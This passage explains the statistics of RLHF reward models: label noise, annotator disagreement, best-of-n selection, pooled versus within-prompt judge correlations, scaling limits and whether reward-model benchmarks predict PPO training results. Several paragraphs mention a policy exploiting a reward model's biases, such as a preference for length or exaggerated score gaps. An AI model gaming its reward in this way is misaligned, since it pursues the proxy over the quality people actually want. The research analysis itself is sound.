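A reward model can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from. If everyone would prefer the same answer in each pair, but mistakes reverse a quarter of the labels, the labels are right 75% of the time. With enough labels, a reward model could still learn the right answer to nearly every pair. The main effect of the mistakes is that training requires more labels. If mistakes reverse a fraction f of the labels, each label carries about (1 − 2f)² as much information as a clean one, by the same squared rule as for a judge's J. When a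 quarter are reversed, training therefore requires about four times as many labels.

Noisy test labels pull every reward model's measured accuracy towards 50% by the same factor, and more training data can't remove this effect. If a quarter of the test labels are reversed, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, and a perfect one scores only 75%.

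All of this assumes that mistakes are equally common on every kind of pair. If 60% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the error rate f is above one half for those pairs, and collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference.

### Training on pairs that divide annotators

In 2023, Gooding and Mansoor tested how annotator agreement in the training data affects a reward model. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture matching the range of agreement in the full data, and a random sample. They trained one reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other pairs.

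The mixture produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement pairs produced clearly the least accurate. This is to be expected, since a vote on a 55–45 pair is very weak evidence of which answer most people prefer. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. For relevance, the rank correlation was 0.74 with the mixture, 0.51 with high-agreement pairs and 0.09 with low-agreement pairs.

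Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small summarization model. The mixture again did best. The high-agreement reward model was accurate on the test pairs, but training with it did not improve two of the three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. They suggest that a reward model learns only superficial signs of quality from obvious comparisons. The study is suggestive at best, because it used one reward model per dataset and ROUGE is a crude measure of the results.

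In a newer experiment, Fang and colleagues trained two reward models on MultiPref, where annotators often disagree. One learned from the share of annotators who preferred each answer, and the other learned only the majority's choice. The majority-label model was more accurate on RewardBench, at 75.9% against 71.7%, and the two did about equally well at picking the best of several answers. But in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, results with the majority-label model soon deteriorated.

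A 3–1 split and a unanimous vote get the same majority label, so the reward model trained on majority labels gave larger score gaps on contested pairs. Those exaggerated gaps may have given the policy (the language model in training) more to exploit. However, another reward model graded the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show which policy people would prefer.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

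The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks one. Suppose that among answers to the same prompt, reward and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The expected gain follows in three steps:

1. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge would gain that much quality.
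2. The reward model picks the answer with the highest reward, so the chosen answer's reward is 1.77 standard deviations above average.
3. An answer whose reward is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality only r standard deviations above average. The expected gain is therefore r × 1.77.

With r = 0.5, using the reward model to choose from 16 answers gains 0.88 standard deviations, half of what a perfect judge would gain. A perfect judge could get about the same gain from three answers. To match a perfect judge's gain from 16 answers, this reward model would have to choose from nearly 3,000.

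By the same calculation, selection also raises the error part of the reward, by √(1 − r²) × 1.77, or 1.53 standard deviations when r is 0.5. If the errors are random, this has no further consequence. But if they all come from a preference for length, and the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 words, the chosen answers will be 153 words longer than average.

Training makes the difference between random errors and a preference for length more important. Random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts and largely cancel out, so they mostly slow training down. A preference for length pushes the same way on every prompt, and the policy can learn to write longer answers than any the reward model saw during its own training. The correlation of 0.5 may not hold for such answers.

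*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that many reward models picked worse answers on a coding benchmark as the number of candidates grew, whereas under the normal model more candidates always help. A preference for longer answers may be part of the reason. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, a baseline that favours longer answers was right 50% of the time in mathematics but only 31% of the time in coding.

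### When a pooled correlation misleads

The r in this calculation is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality among answers to the same prompt. Researchers usually report a correlation pooled over all prompts, which can be much higher. Suppose some prompts are so easy that all the answers to them are good. A judge that gives high scores on those prompts will correlate well with true quality, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

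In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice.

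Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The pooled correlation is therefore

0.47 = √(0.74 × 0.81) × correlation between prompt averages + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27

The last term is only 0.06. If GPT-5 had been unable to rank answers to the same prompt, its pooled correlation would still have been about 0.41.

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts.

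| Judge | Pooled correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

In the normal model, the share of the possible gain equals the correlation within prompts. All five judges come within six percentage points of this prediction, so the formula seems to work well even though real scores aren't normally distributed. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, so the ranking of the judges is less certain.

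Ties account for part of GPT-5's poor result. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When it compared two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible gain, versus 21% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. But in smaller tests with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, for both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini. Rescaling the scores to match the reference more closely raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average, but it didn't help choose better answers because it can't change which answer scores highest.

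Easy comparisons also inflate the figures. Adding a deliberately bad answer for each prompt raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four answers.

### How far can more noisy labels take training?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much quality a policy can gain from M preference labels. Their model treats the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

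gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a K of about 1.84, which limits the gain to 1.92σ, close to the 1.77σ that a perfect judge achieves.

The second term in the brackets is the limit set by the data. Once K exceeds it, moving further from the starting model can't improve true quality, and optimizing against an imperfect reward model risks reducing it. With 1,000 labels, if one in 1,000 possible answers is relevant, the limit is 1.48σ, so even best-of-16 selection optimizes further than the labels can support.

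The same upper limit applies when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people often pick the worse of two similar answers. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, apart from some details about p, a good method can reach a fixed fraction of the limit. The fraction depends on the amount of noise, but the gain still grows as the square root of log M. The proof compares each answer with many others, so random mistakes average out in each answer's share of wins.

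This growth is very slow, so losing some information to random noise isn't disastrous. If noise makes 300,000 labels only as informative as 75,000 clean ones, √(log M) falls by about 6%. This is only a rough guide to the loss, because the formula doesn't specify its constants.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated a large reward model as the standard for true quality and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. In the noisy condition, 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. For the smallest reward models, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in the best gain with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones. But with noisy labels, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted equally well.

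These results are encouraging about random noise, but they don't cover systematic error. The theory assumes that each label's error is independent once the true qualities are known, and the experiments generated labels the same way. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so they couldn't show what happens when a policy learns to exploit a reward model's biases.

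### Do benchmark scores predict the results?

Testing a reward model by training a policy with it takes a lot of time and computing power, so developers hope that benchmark scores will predict the outcome. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, both for selecting the best of several responses and for training. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must find the one correct answer among four.

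In a test of selection, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to prompts from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The correlation between their RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. The 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models were independent, but many share a base model or training data, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, RewardBench 2 is clearly a good predictor of selection across a wide range of reward models.

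They ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They deliberately made three of the models bad by training them on reversed preferences. Nine others came from the same lineage as the policy and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. The last five were mismatched because they came from a different base model (Llama 8B Instruct) or had trained on different prompts.

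The table shows correlations between benchmark scores and PPO results, calculated from the scores Malik and colleagues published. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) is Frick and colleagues' benchmark. One part uses Chatbot Arena votes, and the other uses answers that a program can check.

| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the three bad models | Nine matched models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
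| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 | −0.44 |

Every benchmark seems to predict training results well only when the 17 reward models include the three bad ones, which nobody would use. With the other 14, all four correlations are negative. For RewardBench 2, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.36 to 0.89 with all 17 models, −0.91 to −0.31 with 14, and −0.79 to 0.49 with the nine matched models. These intervals assume roughly normal data, so they are approximate, especially when the bad models are included.

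The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO training with it raised the policy's average score on nine tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training with a matched reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the average to 60.2.

Frick and colleagues had already reported a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among top reward models. They trained language models with several reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena compare the language models' responses. They built the PPE benchmark to predict these results better. But in Malik and colleagues' runs, PPE's correctness scores fail in much the same way as RewardBench's, so a better set of test questions may not solve the problem.

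### How much of this could noise explain?

By Spearman's formula, noise in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them. If mistakes in the test labels reverse the same share of labels for every reward model, they shrink all the accuracies by the same factor, which doesn't change the correlation. Sampling error does weaken it, because the benchmark has a limited number of prompts. For RewardBench 2, that error is about 1.3 points, compared with a standard deviation of 5.9 points among the nine matched reward models, so it would reduce a correlation by only about 2%.

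Noise in the training results could matter far more. The nine matched models all had PPO scores between 59.5 and 60.7, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. If repeating a run typically changed its score by 0.3 points, about 59% of the variance would be noise, and even a perfect benchmark would have a correlation of at most about 0.64 with the scores. With only nine models, chance can easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.67 and 0.67. The matched runs therefore can't show whether benchmark scores predict small differences in training results. They do suggest that training results may differ little among reward models that meet a fairly low standard of accuracy.

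On average, the mismatched reward models scored 8.8 points higher than the matched ones on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained on them with PPO scored 3.6 points lower (95% interval about 1.8 to 5.4). Noise can't explain this pattern, because random error pulls a correlation towards zero and doesn't tend to reverse it. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Most of the negative correlation among the 14 ordinary reward models must therefore come from a real mismatch between the reward model and the policy.

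### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy may not predict training results because accuracy depends only on the order in which the model ranks answers, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*).

Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time, a terrible one very rarely, and a mediocre one otherwise. Two reward models score these answers from −1 to 1.

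| Answer | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Terrible | −1 | 0.5 |

X ranks all three answers correctly, while Y wrongly puts the terrible answer above the mediocre one. X is at least as good as Y for choosing the best of several answers, because only the order matters. In training, though, the push from the mediocre answer towards the good one is proportional to the gap between their scores, so it is 80 times stronger with Y. The gap is small with X because X uses nearly its whole scale to separate the terrible answer, which the policy almost never writes, from the other two.

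Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores over a policy's own answers the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. In a simplified setting where the policy stores a separate probability for each answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the link between variance and speed. In some cases, training on a proxy reward model gave better results than training on the true reward.

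Noisy labels are not necessarily a serious problem in themselves. If noise shrinks all the score gaps by about the same factor, rescaling the rewards restores them. Problems arise when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that a policy tends to write.

The same reward model can have a high variance with one policy and a low variance with another, so a benchmark that ignores the policy cannot measure this variance. Low variance may explain why the Llama-based reward models were excellent at selecting Tulu's answers but poor at training it. Another possible explanation is that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family, as Malik and colleagues found, which could push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a base model from the policy's own lineage, instead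 of using the high-scoring model itself.
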